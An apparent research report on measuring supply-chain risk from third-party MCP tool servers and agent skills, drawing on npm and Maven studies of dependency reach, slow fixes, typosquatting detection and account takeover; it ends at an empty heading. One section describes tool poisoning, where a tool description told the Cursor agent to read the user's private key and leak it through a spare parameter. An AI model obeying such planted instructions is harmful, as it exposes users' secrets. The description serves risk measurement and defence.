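# Measuring ecosystem-wide risk from third-party tool servers used by AI agents

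## Tool servers, skills, registries and the meaning of exposure

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as opening a file, querying a database or sending an email, and the software around it carries them out. Many of these abilities come from add-ons. Some add-ons come from the company that makes the agent, but third parties write a great many and publish them in open online catalogues called registries. Installing an add-on takes about a minute and often gives its author's code some access to the user's files or accounts.

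Programmers have long used similar registries. npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python, let anyone publish a package for anyone else to install, and attackers have used both. The total harm that the newer add-ons could do across all their users depends on what an add-on can access and on what one chooses to count.

### Adding a tool server, step by step

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common interface between AI applications and outside programs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A tool server, or MCP server, is a program that provides tools an agent can call through this interface.

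*Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) traces what happens when a user adds a tool server in four applications, including Cursor and Claude Desktop. The user first adds an entry to a configuration file. For a server that runs on the user's own machine, the entry contains the command that starts it and often an access token. In one example, the command starts GitHub's server and passes it a GitHub token. For a server that runs elsewhere, a web address is enough. The application, called the host, then creates a client that connects to that one server. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, parameters and plain-language description.

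The host merges these with the tools of every other connected server and sends the whole list to the model, together with the user's request and the conversation so far. The model reads the descriptions, picks a tool and fills in the parameters. The client sends a `tools/call` request, the server runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model, where it can affect the next action. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that a server should receive only the information it needs, while the full conversation stays with the host.

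So the model has read a stranger's text before any tool runs, and a tool that runs has whatever access the user gave it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* tells client makers to warn users that local servers run with the same privileges as the client. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, scanned the source code of 2,562 servers for calls to sensitive functions. They found network functions in 1,438 servers (56%), system functions such as starting other programs in 1,237 (48%) and file functions in 613 (24%). These calls aren't evidence of wrongdoing, since a weather tool, for example, has to use the network. The counts show how many servers already contain functions that an attacker could use after compromising them.

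Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification, states that a human should always be able to refuse a tool call. The hosts that Li and Gao examined ask for confirmation by default, but they also offer an automatic mode that skips this step. Servers can label a tool as read-only or destructive to help clients decide when to ask, but a dishonest server can mislabel its tools, and clients must distrust labels from untrusted servers. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) conceded on its blog that most clients trust any server once it is installed and draw no finer distinctions.

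### Local servers, remote servers and skills

The word "server" is misleading here, and Willison (2025) advised readers to think of MCP servers as programs they usually install and run on their own computers. That describes a local server, which typically comes from npm or PyPI and serves one client. A remote server runs on its operator's machine and typically serves many clients at once. Remote servers have since become the larger group in the official MCP registry. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found that on 22 August 2026, 49.7% of listed servers were remote only, 43.6% were local only and 5.1% offered both.

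A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn how to do a task. Anthropic introduced the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* and made it an open standard in December 2025. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* describes how skills load in stages. At startup the model sees only the skill's name and a short description. When a request matches the description, the model reads the main instruction file, and it opens further files or runs bundled scripts only if the task calls for them. Only a script's output enters the model's context, so the model may run a program it has not read. The script's network access depends on the product. Skills used through Anthropic's programming interface run in a container without network access, while those in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, have the same network access as any other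 program on the computer.

The official MCP registry doesn't store this code. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, each entry points to a package on npm, PyPI or a similar host, or to a remote address. The registry checks that the publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name, but it leaves security scanning to the package registries and to marketplaces that reuse its data. Its entries also don't contain the text that the model will read. The entry format has no place for tool definitions, and *Same Name, Different Server*, a 2026 census of the registry, found none in 72,606 version records. Anyone who wants to inspect a tool's description has to get it from the server or its source code.

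### How far the comparison with packages holds

The comparison to packages is close for local servers, which usually are packages. A local server brings transitive dependencies, which are components pulled in because something the user installed needs them, directly or through other components. It also updates like a package, sometimes without the user noticing. Li and Gao point out that `npx`, a common command for starting local servers, automatically fetches the latest version from npm. The comparison also fits skills. Anthropic advises users to treat adding a skill like installing software, and warns that even a trustworthy skill can become unsafe when something it depends on changes.

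An ordinary software package can do harm through its code, but a tool server or skill can also do harm through the text it gives the model. The security company Invariant Labs uses the name "tool poisoning" for hiding instructions to the model in a tool's description. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrates the technique with a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description told the model to first read the user's private login key and pass the contents along in a spare parameter. The Cursor agent did so, and the confirmation window hid the stolen key from view. This matters for measurement because a scanner that looks only for malicious code could pass this tool, since its code only adds two numbers.

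Li and Gao tested poisoned descriptions on ten pairings of host and model, with five runs each. When the hidden text told the model to misuse the host's own built-in tools, the attack succeeded in all five runs for seven of the ten pairings. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and have been replaced by stronger ones, so the rate is a poor guide to today's agents. Li and Gao also searched 44,499 tools extracted from published Python servers and found 14 with malicious descriptions, most of them apparently demonstrations. Their filter caught only descriptions containing a particular attention-grabbing tag, so 14 is a minimum. Because an attack can be easy to carry out but rare in practice, a risk estimate needs to account for both how easily it works and how common it is.

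The other difference is that a remote server can change without an update. With a package, new behaviour normally arrives as a new version, which leaves a trace. For local servers distributed as a single bundled file, the Model Context Protocol documentation requires a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, which clients check before installing. Clients cannot check a program on someone else's machine this way. The registry's record of a published version is immutable, but the operator can replace everything behind the address in that record. The specification expressly allows a server's tools to change over time and recommends, but does not require, that the server notify its clients. Since July 2026, tool lists have also carried a time limit, which according to the Model Context Protocol project tells clients how long a list stays fresh. This helps a client decide when to request the list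 again, but does not check the new text.

Silent drift is a change in what a listed server says or points to while its name and identifiers stay the same. It is unclear how often the live tools drift. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the registry's descriptions for 89 days, but its data does not include the tools themselves.

### Three ways a server causes harm

Some servers have security flaws that their developers did not intend. Willison repeats an example by Elena Cross, in which a notification tool pastes the text of a message straight into a system command. A carefully worded message can then run as a command of its own. The flaw causes harm when an attacker finds a way to feed text to the tool, and it may go unexploited for years.

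Other servers are malicious from the start, and their publishers need a way to attract users. One way is typosquatting, or publishing a malicious item under a name easily mistaken for a trusted one. Li and Gao give the example of a server called `github-mcp` that is made to look like GitHub's own.

In the third case, takeover, an attacker gains control of a good server after people have come to rely on it. Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries in mid-2025 and found that four of those registries depended almost entirely on links to GitHub. When a developer deletes or renames a GitHub account, the old name can become available. An attacker can then register it, recreate the project and inherit every link that still points there. Li and Gao counted 304 servers that were vulnerable to this, which is not a count of actual takeovers. An author who turns against their own users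 produces the same pattern over time, so the two cases should be grouped together for measurement.

These cases need separate estimates because each check catches some and misses others. A review when a server is listed can catch a bad name or a poisoned description, but it can't catch a takeover that happens later. Code review may find an unintentional flaw, which the server's author will want to help fix.

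### A formula for exposure

Exposure is how much harm a flaw or a malicious item could do, given how many installations have it, what it can reach there and for how long. For a whole ecosystem it is a sum over all items *i*:

**E = Σᵢ nᵢ × qᵢ × sᵢ × dᵢ**

Here *n* is the number of installations of the item, and *q* is the probability that it has a flaw or is compromised during the period. The severity, *s*, reflects the access the item has in a typical installation, and *d* is the number of days the problem lasts if it occurs. The result is in severity-weighted installation-days, which are useful for comparing items or policies. It can forecast losses only if someone can express *s* as money or records lost per day.

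Counting registry listings does not give *n*, because a listed server may not be installed anywhere. Afsar drew 400 npm-based local servers at random from the registry and tried to start each one once, without credentials or repairs. Only 48.8% started; 37.5% failed outright and 13.3% required credentials. A few more might have started on a second attempt, but many listings probably have no working installation. For remote servers, *n* has to count connected users, since one running copy may serve thousands of people. *n* also doesn't show who the users are, and ten installations at a hospital are worth more to an attacker than ten on hobbyists' laptops.

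A single *q* does not distinguish flaws that nobody will ever exploit from attacks already under way. It also does not show whether servers are likely to be compromised together. Suppose 100 servers each have a 1% chance of compromise. The expected number of compromised servers is one, whether or not the compromises are correlated. If they are independent, the probability of ten or more at once is below one in a million. If all 100 servers rely on the same component and fail only when it does, there is a 1% chance of losing all of them. E is the same in both cases, so it needs a worst-case figure alongside it wherever items share dependencies or publishers.

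Severity depends on the setting as much as on the item. A skill confined to a container without network access has a smaller *s* than the same skill on a developer's laptop. Severity also depends on what else the agent is connected to, and the Model Context Protocol project's blog even calls risk a property of the session rather than of any single server. Using one *s* per item averages over these differences.

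Multiplying by *d* assumes that harm builds up by the same amount each day. That fits a backdoor that copies each outgoing email, but it fits a stolen password poorly, because the theft takes a second and the thief can keep using the password long after the server is gone. The end date is also hard to determine, because removing an item from a registry does not delete the copies on people's machines.

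The factors are also correlated. Attackers have reason to prefer popular servers, and users of popular servers may notice problems sooner. The formula requires multiplying the factors for each item and then adding the results, so multiplying four ecosystem-wide averages instead can give a very different total.

### Three servers, three prevalence figures

Prevalence, the share of a stated population that has a given flaw, is far easier to measure than exposure, and published studies mostly report it. Its value depends on whether the population is servers or installations. Suppose a registry lists three servers and 100 people use them, none installing the same server twice. Server A has 90 users and no known flaw. Server B has 20 users, server C has 10, and both are flawed. Prevalence is then 67% among servers and 25% among installations.

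Prevalence is 67% per listing (two of three) and 25% per installation (30 of 120). Prevalence per user depends on how many people have both B and C, which installation counts alone cannot show. If nobody has both, 30 of the 100 people have a flawed server, and if everyone with C also has B, only 20 do. A registry operator deciding how many entries to review needs the per-listing figure, while a company asking how many of its staff are affected needs the per-user figure.

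Li and colleagues' finding that 56% of servers had network functions counts each listed server equally, however widely it is used. Most figures from scanning a catalogue do the same, and they also depend on which catalogue was scanned. Li and Gao found only 2,626 server links that appeared in all four of the link-based registries they collected. If little-used servers are worse than popular ones, figures that count each listing equally overstate the risk to a typical installation. Li and colleagues found the largest number of sensitive calls among projects with ten or fewer GitHub stars, but they reported a total rather than a rate, so the reason may be that there are more such projects.

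Adding the remaining factors changes the ranking again. Suppose A and C handle email, with a severity of 10, and B looks up the weather, with a severity of 1. B and C are certainly flawed, so *q* is 1 for both. A has a 1% chance of being taken over for ten days.

| Server | Installations (*n*) | Probability (*q*) | Severity (*s*) | Days (*d*) | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
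| B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 600 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 10 | 60 | 6,000 |

Server C has 8% of the installations but 90% of the total exposure, which is 6,690. Fixing it after six days instead of sixty would reduce the total to 1,290. A survey on day five would give the same three prevalence figures in either case.

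## npm's dependency graph and how vulnerabilities spread through it

The three servers in the worked example above failed separately, but local servers that share a dependency can fail together. Before tool servers existed, researchers were already measuring how flaws spread through npm's shared dependencies. Their methods apply directly to local servers and, with some changes, to skills, which have their own dependency graph. Their results help estimate how likely a flaw is (*q*) and how long it lasts (*d*).

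### Package reach and maintainer reach

Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, built a graph of npm from the public records of every package released up to April 2018. Each package is a node, and an arrow runs from one package to another if the first needs the second in order to run. The graph had 676,539 packages and about 4.5 million arrows. They defined four quantities on it:

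- The *package reach* of a package is the set of all packages that depend on it, directly or through others.
- The *implicitly trusted packages* of a package are all the packages it depends on, directly or through others.
- The *maintainer reach* of a person is the combined reach of every package that person can publish, counting each reached package once.
- The *implicitly trusted maintainers* of a package are all the people who can publish at least one of its trusted packages.

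Take six packages as an example. Ann publishes `parse`, Ben publishes `web` and `mail`, and Cara publishes the other three.

| Package | Depends directly on | Package reach | Trusted packages | Trusted maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `parse` | nothing | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| `web` | `parse` | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| `mail` | `parse` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `shop` | `web` | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| `blog` | `web`, `mail` | 0 | 3 | 2 |
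| `clock` | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who installs `blog` chooses one package by Cara but also gets three by Ann and Ben. Ann's maintainer reach is four. Ben's is two, because `blog` depends on both of his packages but counts only once.

The reach and trusted-packages columns both add up to seven because they count the same pairs of packages from opposite ends. The two averages must therefore be equal in any graph, as Zimmermann and colleagues point out. Yet for 2018 they report an average reach of about 230 packages and an average of about 80 trusted packages. These averages can't both be right for the same graph, so they deserve less weight than the figures for the most influential packages and people.

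The top five packages by reach each reached between 134,774 and 166,086 others, or 20% to 25% of npm. The number of maintainers who each reached more than 10,000 packages rose from 59 in 2015 to 391. Twenty maintainers together reached more than half of npm. Zimmermann and colleagues found these twenty by starting with the most influential maintainer and repeatedly adding whoever reached the most packages that the group didn't already reach. This method doesn't always find the smallest possible group, so an attacker might need fewer than twenty accounts to reach half of npm.

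In 2018, an attacker persuaded the maintainer of a package called `event-stream` to hand over publishing rights, then used the package to spread code that stole Bitcoin. `event-stream` had a reach of 5,466, and 1,165 other packages had a reach at least as large.

The same concentration could make packages easier to protect. In a simulation, vetting about 140 maintainers halved the average number of unvetted maintainers behind a package, and vetting the code of 300 packages halved the average number of unvetted packages. The simulation treats every vetted maintainer as safe, although a vetted maintainer can still have a password stolen. New releases also need vetting, and one new release of each of the 400 most popular packages adds up to more than 100,000 changed lines.

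Package reach can't be used as *n*, the number of installations, because it counts each published package once, however many people use it, and leaves out private applications. It is more useful for the worst-case figure because it shows how many packages could fail together.

### How much of npm inherits a known flaw

Decan, Mens and Constantinou studied 399 npm vulnerabilities in 2018, looking only at direct dependents. Zerouali, Mens and colleagues report in *On the Impact of Security Vulnerabilities in the npm and RubyGems* (2021) that the study found vulnerabilities often went undisclosed for a long time, and that for 15% of them, maintainers released a fix only after the public announcement or never did. Zimmermann and colleagues report that the study also found more than half of the dependent packages still had the flaw after a fix came out. One cause was version constraints, which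 specify the versions of a dependency that a package accepts. npm won't install a fixed version outside that range.

Zerouali and colleagues extended the analysis to indirect dependencies, using a list of 2,118 npm vulnerabilities kept by the security company Snyk. They found a vulnerable dependency in 42.1% of the latest npm releases. 15.7% of releases had a vulnerable direct dependency and 36.5% had a vulnerable indirect one, with some releases having both. Checking only direct dependencies would therefore miss most of the affected releases.

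A simple search of the dependency graph can still give the wrong answer, because npm doesn't always install the newest version a package accepts. Suppose `blog` requires version 1.1 of `parse`, while `mail` accepts anything from 1.1 up to 2.0. The search would give `mail` the newest accepted version, 1.2, along with whatever 1.2 depends on. npm would normally reuse the copy of 1.1 already installed. If a vulnerability first appeared in 1.2, the search would report it even though the user doesn't have it.

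Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying the Vulnerability Propagation and Its Evolution via Dependency Trees*, wrote a program that follows npm's actual installation rules. When checked against real installations, it found 98.1% of the vulnerable components, while a simpler search found 97.7%. The program also found 92.6% of the dependency paths leading to those components, compared with 78.3% for the simpler search. The simpler search is therefore good enough for estimating prevalence, but it is a poor guide to which dependency a developer should change. An affected package version had, on average, about four vulnerable components and more than 30 paths leading to them, so updating one dependency may leave the flaw in place.

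The newest large measurement is *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026). It uses a random sample from a September 2023 list of npm packages, excluding those that were no longer available or were placeholders. Of the remaining 1,077,946 packages, 21.6% had a known vulnerability in their dependencies.

| Study | Date of npm data | Vulnerabilities on the list | Share of packages affected |
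|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues | April 2018 | 609, counted only while unfixed | 30–40% for most of the years studied |
| Zerouali and colleagues | January 2020 | 2,118 | 42.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | End of 2020 | 815 | 16.2% |
| Robinson and colleagues | September 2023 | 1,515 | 21.6% |

The drop from 42.1% to 16.2% within a year hardly reflects an improvement in npm, since Zerouali and colleagues used a vulnerability list more than twice as long as Liu and colleagues' list. Researchers find more affected packages with a longer list, even if the packages are the same. The same would be true of a census of tool servers.

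All the studies that checked whether a few packages or vulnerabilities account for much of the risk found that they do. In 2020, 50 packages accounted for 90% of the vulnerabilities in npm dependencies. Robinson and colleagues counted each vulnerability once for every package that inherited it, which gave 2.15 million cases, and 23 vulnerabilities made up half of them. Fixing the 20 most common vulnerabilities everywhere would remove 47% of the cases but clear only 16% of the affected packages, because most of the packages have other vulnerabilities too. Fixing a few common vulnerabilities can therefore cut exposure substantially with much less effect on prevalence, the share of packages with at least one vulnerability. Fixing the top 200 would remove 93% of the cases and clear 74% of the affected packages.

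Many of these flaws are several steps away from the package that inherits them. Zerouali and colleagues found that the deepest vulnerable dependency of an affected npm package was most often at depth four. Robinson and colleagues found that packages with the most widespread vulnerabilities had most of their dependencies at depths four to six. These packages are not typical of npm. Those that inherited the most common flaw averaged 812 dependencies, while 39% of the whole sample had none.

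Maven Central, the main registry for Java, has a similarly dense network. *Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network* (2025) reports more than 119 million dependency links. Its detailed analysis covers only a sample that follows links two steps out from selected packages, so it can't show how deep dependency chains usually go. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traced 832 Maven vulnerabilities to the projects that depended on the affected code. The most widespread 10% of these vulnerabilities accounted for 72.1% of all pairs of a vulnerability and a dependent project.

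### Whether anything calls the flawed code

A package can depend on flawed code without ever running it. In the six-package example, suppose the flaw is in the part of `parse` that reads dates. `web` uses that part, but `mail` doesn't. `shop` calls `web`'s date feature, while `blog` uses `web` only for other things. Four packages have the flaw in their dependencies, but only `web` and `shop` can trigger it.

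Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023), in *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation*, tested this on about three million package versions released on Maven Central between September 2021 and September 2022. They first looked up the code change that fixed each vulnerability and marked the functions it altered as vulnerable. For each package, they then built a call graph (a map of which functions can call which others) that covered the package and all its dependencies. Finally, they searched for a path from the package's own functions to a marked one. The analysis took about two months on a large server.

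About 40% of the versions had a known vulnerability somewhere in their dependencies, but only 1.2% of those, roughly 14,000 versions or 0.5% of the dataset, had a path to the vulnerable code. Counting only the versions that can call the vulnerable code also changes how vulnerabilities rank, and so which ones a team should fix first. A flaw in the networking library `netty-codec-http` was in the dependencies of 142,177 versions, but only 90 could call it. A flaw in `dom4j`, which reads XML files, was in the dependencies of 47,820 versions, and 1,438 could call it.

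Indirect dependencies still mattered, since an analysis of direct dependencies alone found 56% of the versions that could call vulnerable code, while one that went three levels deep found 94%.

The 0.5% could be too high or too low. Mir and colleagues assumed that outsiders can call any function not marked private, and they did not check whether an attacker could supply the input that triggers the flaw. Both choices inflate the figure. But the method can mark a function as vulnerable only when it has the code change that fixed it, so some of the fall from 40% may come from missing records. A call graph built without running the program may also miss calls where a Java program chooses the function by name while running.

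Applying the Maven ratio to npm is also risky, because many npm packages contain only a few lines and a developer who installs one probably uses most of it. Zerouali and colleagues cite a study of 60 JavaScript packages in which many outdated projects did not use the vulnerable functions. Counting only the projects that use those functions would therefore probably lower npm estimates too, but 60 packages are too few to show by how much.

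Reachability analysis is of little use against malicious code. When Zimmermann and colleagues wrote, npm ran each package's installation scripts with the user's permissions, before any program had called the package's functions. In July 2018 an attacker tried to use such a script in the package `eslint-scope` to send users' files to a remote server. A poisoned tool description is similar because the model reads it whether or not anyone calls the tool. Reachable code is therefore a better basis for *q* when the flaw is accidental, but the full list of dependencies is better when an attacker may have planted the code.

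### How slowly fixes travel

A fix protects downstream projects only once they install it. Robinson and colleagues measured how long npm vulnerabilities took to reach the earlier stages, a published fix and a public record. Half had a fix within 59 months of the first vulnerable release, and half had a public record within 71 months. For 83.1%, the fix came out before the public record. The 59 months may be an overestimate. Mir and colleagues noticed that security reports often give only the last affected version, which makes every older version look vulnerable. If npm's records also leave out the first affected version, some of these flaws are newer than they seem.

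Fixes also tend to arrive mixed with other changes. *Lags in the Release, Adoption, and Propagation of npm Vulnerability Fixes* (Chinthanet, Kula and colleagues, 2019) examined 231 npm releases that fixed a vulnerability. The median fix was 10 lines long, but the median release changed 219 lines. Only 64.5% were patch releases, which npm's version numbering reserves for small, compatible repairs. The rest were larger updates, which version constraints are more likely to block and which take developers more work to adopt. The release itself can also be delayed. The developers of `socket.io`, a networking library, accepted one fix in April 2012 and released it 89 days later.

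Liu and colleagues tracked what npm would install for 53,541 package versions over time. They recorded 243,448 cases of a vulnerability entering a dependency tree. In 60% of these, a later release somewhere in the tree removed the vulnerability, after 371 days on average. The other 40% were still there when the study ended, so the average for all cases must be longer. The count starts when the flawed version enters the tree, usually before anyone knows about the flaw, so these figures do not measure how fast people react to news of it. They also describe only fresh installations, and an installed copy that is never updated would keep the flaw.

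Routes often remained for one of two reasons. In 53% of the routes that remained, a package required one exact version of a dependency, compared with 26% of the routes that disappeared. In 62%, the newest version that the constraint allowed was vulnerable, compared with 16%. The maintainer of the dependent package has to fix the first problem, and the maintainer of the vulnerable package usually has to fix the second.

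Hasan and colleagues separated these two sources of delay in Maven. For about 82% of the vulnerabilities whose full timeline they could reconstruct, a fixed release existed before the flaw was announced in the US National Vulnerability Database. Projects could have updated before the announcement, but 85.3% of the 1,677 updates the researchers could date came after it. The remaining 18% of vulnerabilities had no fixed release when they were announced, and projects waited from a few days to more than four months for one.

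### What audit warnings and automated updates achieved

npm has a command, `npm audit`, that compares a project's dependencies with a list of known vulnerabilities and warns about matches. A companion command, `npm audit fix`, tries to install safer versions. Liu and colleagues ran it on 460 popular JavaScript projects, of which 262 had vulnerable dependencies. It reduced the number of vulnerable components in at least 99 of them and made no difference in at least 86. Their own repair program did better in 77 projects and worse in 30, partly because `npm audit fix` sometimes overrides the developer's version constraints.

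This test measures what the command can repair when someone runs it. It doesn't show whether the warnings lead developers to act sooner, and there seems to be little direct evidence on that. An audit also can't warn about a malicious package until somebody has reported it.

There is more evidence on Dependabot, a GitHub tool that writes dependency updates and submits them as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's developers can accept or reject. Its security updates respond to known vulnerabilities, and its version updates propose new releases whether or not they fix a flaw. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022) reports that projects accepted 74.5% of the security requests but took longer over them than over other updates. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) summarises other research in which developers accepted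 most security requests, often within a day. Acceptance rates show that developers are willing to use the tool, but measuring how much time it saves requires comparing projects with and without it.

Hasan and colleagues made that comparison for Maven. The median time from a fixed release to its adoption was 10.4 days in projects that had turned on Dependabot's version updates and 110.6 days in projects without Dependabot. This part of *d* was therefore about 90% shorter with version updates on, but the tool probably didn't cause the whole difference, because it wasn't assigned at random and teams that turn on automatic updates may also be more careful in other ways. Only 8.5% of the adoptions came from projects with version updates turned on at the time, so the shorter median is based on roughly 140 cases. Both medians also leave out projects that never updated.

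Most of the updates seem to have been routine maintenance. Hasan and colleagues found a related pull request or discussion for 978 of the 1,677 adoptions, and in a sample of these only 7% mentioned the vulnerability. Regular version updates may do well partly because they don't depend on a developer noticing a warning. But they can also install a malicious release within days of its publication, a risk that release delays are meant to reduce.

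## Confusing names and abandoned maintainers, from packages to tool servers

Installing updates promptly doesn't protect a developer who installs the wrong package, or the right package after an attacker has taken over its maintainer's account. Both attacks can start from public information, such as lists of popular names or maintainers' email addresses. Researchers can search the same information to count opportunities for these attacks, but it is much harder to count how many attackers use them.

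### Ways to imitate a name

Typosquatting in the narrow sense relies on typing errors. *Beyond Typosquatting* (Neupane, Holmes et al., 2023) catalogued a wider range of naming tricks and found that existing tools missed most of the confusable pairs. *ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar et al., 2025) extended the catalogue to registries where a name also includes its owner.

| Trick | Trusted name | Imitation |
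|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | `crypto` | `crypt` |
| Other spelling | `colorama` | `colourama` |
| Reordered words | `python-nmap` | `nmap-python` |
| Similar meaning | `bz2file` | `bzip` |
| Added word | `express` | `auth-express` |
| Swapped scope | `@cicada/render` | `cicada-render` |
| Imitated owner | `meta-llama` | `facebook-llama` |

A scope is a prefix, such as `@cicada/`, that belongs to one npm account or organisation. The attacker in the sixth row can't publish under that prefix, so they include its text in an ordinary package name.

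Misspelled names seem to be a minority among malicious packages. According to *Beyond Typos*, by the security company Sonatype, 91% of confirmed malicious packages in its data had names resembling plausible add-ons or variants, and 9% had misspelled names. The data covered 4,309 packages, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Move Past Typosquatting to Realistic Package Impersonation*. The percentages don't reflect how often each package was installed.

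Language models have added another source of confusion, because they sometimes recommend packages that don't exist when writing code. An attacker can register the invented name and wait for someone to follow the advice. Comparing the name with those of popular packages won't help if it doesn't resemble any real one.

### How a detector compares two names

Jiang and colleagues' detector, ConfuGuard, first identifies names that attackers would have reason to imitate. On npm and PyPI, these are the names of packages with at least 5,000 downloads a week. ConfuGuard then compares less popular names with them in two ways.

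One measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one name into the other. Changing `colorama` to `colourama` takes one insertion, while changing `lodash` to `lodahs` takes two replacements, because swapping neighbouring letters doesn't count as a single step. ConfuGuard uses a threshold of two.

The other comparison can find names that are spelled differently but have related meanings. A language tool called FastText converts each name into a vector, a long list of numbers, using the fragments of words that the name contains. Jiang and colleagues adjusted it on about 9.1 million package names. The similarity of two vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

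**cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)**

The similarity score for two names is 1 when their vectors point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. ConfuGuard's usual cut-off is 0.93, which Jiang and colleagues chose by comparing 1,239 known confusion attacks with random pairs of unrelated names. The vectors caught 90% of the attacks, compared with 80% for Levenshtein distance. Random pairs make an easy test because the hard cases in a real registry are legitimate packages with similar names. The vectors can also miss similarities between short names. `xml` and `yml` differ by one letter but score only 0.7, so the detector needs Levenshtein distance as well.

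Even a low error rate produces many false alerts in a large registry. *Typosquatting in package managers* (2025) describes SpellBound, a 2020 detector with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. npm had about 5.1 million packages in January 2025, and 0.5% of that is about 25,500.

ConfuGuard therefore checks each suspicious package's metadata before raising an alert. A package looks less suspicious if it shares a maintainer with the trusted one, has a clearly different purpose or has more than five versions. A language model applies the rules that require reading a description, and a weighted sum of the results from all the rules gives a risk score. Attackers can fake some of these signs, for instance by publishing six versions in quick succession.

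### Precision and the 301 confirmed threats

Jiang and colleagues also wanted to catch deceptive packages before they contained malware. In 32 of the 240 confirmed npm attacks they had examined, the attacker added the malware five or more days after the first release. But a package with a suspicious name and without malware may be a future attack or may just be badly named, which makes precision hard to measure.

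Precision, the share of alerts that are real, can be calculated from their results for ConfuGuard and for Typomind, the earlier tool by Neupane and colleagues:

| Test data | Detector | Alerts | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled by researchers | ConfuGuard | 538 | 466 | 87% |
| Labelled by researchers | Typomind | 1,601 | 1,137 | 71% |
| Production | ConfuGuard | 683 | 151 | 22% |
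| Production | Typomind | 473 | 151 | 32% |

The two detectors were not tested on exactly the same packages, because ConfuGuard needs metadata that is missing for many removed packages. On the production data, ConfuGuard had lower precision than Typomind but found 84% of the threats it could assess, compared with 51% for Typomind. That comparison favours ConfuGuard, since the production data came from its own deployment.

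Jiang and colleagues report that ConfuGuard cut the false-positive rate from 77% to 13%. The real improvement is probably smaller, because the 77% comes from a sample of the older tool's alerts that excluded confirmed malware, while the 13% comes from the labelled data, which includes hundreds of confirmed attacks.

In three months of production use at a security company, analysts reviewed 1,561 packages flagged by the detector and confirmed 301 as attacks. Only 63 of the 301 were malware. Another 230 had deceptive names but no malicious code yet, and the remaining eight had vulnerabilities or other problems. The analysts labelled the other 1,260 packages false positives, mainly because suspected future attacks are difficult to confirm, so some of those alerts may have been right. A further 37,266 packages were still waiting for review. The 301 cases show that the detector finds threats,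 but without a comparison with an earlier period, we can't tell whether fewer people installed malicious packages.

### Taking over an account through an expired domain

An attacker can also take over the real maintainer's account instead of imitating a package. If a maintainer registered with an email address at a personal domain and later let the domain expire, anyone can buy it, request a password reset and receive the reset email. In 2022 an attacker did this to `ctx`, a PyPI package, and used it to deliver malware, according to TechRadar's *PyPl is blocking hundreds of expired domains to halt malware attacks*.

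Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?*, measured how many npm accounts were vulnerable to this. They collected the public records of 1.63 million packages in June 2021, extracted about 93,000 email domains and looked them up at GoDaddy, a company that sells domains. An automated search listed 5,346 as available. When the researchers checked 50 by hand, 33 weren't for sale, so they checked the entire list and found 2,818 that were. The maintainers with addresses at those domains could publish 8,494 packages.

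Of 14,892 popular packages, meaning those with many downloads or dependents, 33 (about 0.2%) had a maintainer with an expired domain, compared with 0.5% of all packages. But starting from popular packages that nobody had updated for two years, Zahan and colleagues found 15 domains for sale that could give access to 899 packages.

These are counts of possible takeovers, some of which would have failed. The researchers couldn't see which accounts had two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond the password. npm's *Threats and Mitigations* also warns that the addresses in package records don't change when a maintainer updates their account, so some accounts that look vulnerable aren't. The automated search may also have missed some expired domains, which would make the counts too low.

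### How many packages are abandoned

Abandonment can increase exposure because flaws last longer when nobody fixes them, which raises *d*, and because a takeover may be easier when nobody is watching the package, which raises *q*. Estimates of how common abandonment is depend heavily on the definition. Zahan and colleagues counted packages unchanged for two years and got 58.7% of npm. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) gives about 61% for npm and does not separate abandoned packages from finished ones, although many small packages may need no further work.

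Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues used a stricter definition in *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*. They counted a package as abandoned if its maintainers had announced that they were stopping, or if at least two years of regular activity were followed by two years of none. They studied 28,100 packages that had reached 10,000 downloads in some month and had shown real development activity. Between 2015 and 2020, 4,108 of them (15%) became abandoned. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses packages whose activity faded slowly.

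An estimated 78,000 active GitHub projects depended directly on one of these packages when it was abandoned. In a sample of 2,288 such projects, 18% removed the dependency, after an average of 13.5 months. By comparison, 17% of projects installed an ordinary update and 44% installed a security fix, excluding projects that would have received the new version automatically.

Keeping an abandoned package can be reasonable. The 22 maintainers interviewed for *Designing Abandabot* said it depends on how important the package's function is and whether there are alternatives. Clear information seems to help. Miller and colleagues found that at any given time, projects were 1.58 times as likely to remove an abandoned package if its maintainers had announced the end of maintenance, although maintainers who post such a notice may differ in other ways from those who don't. Posting one takes very little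 effort.

### The same openings in tool-server registries

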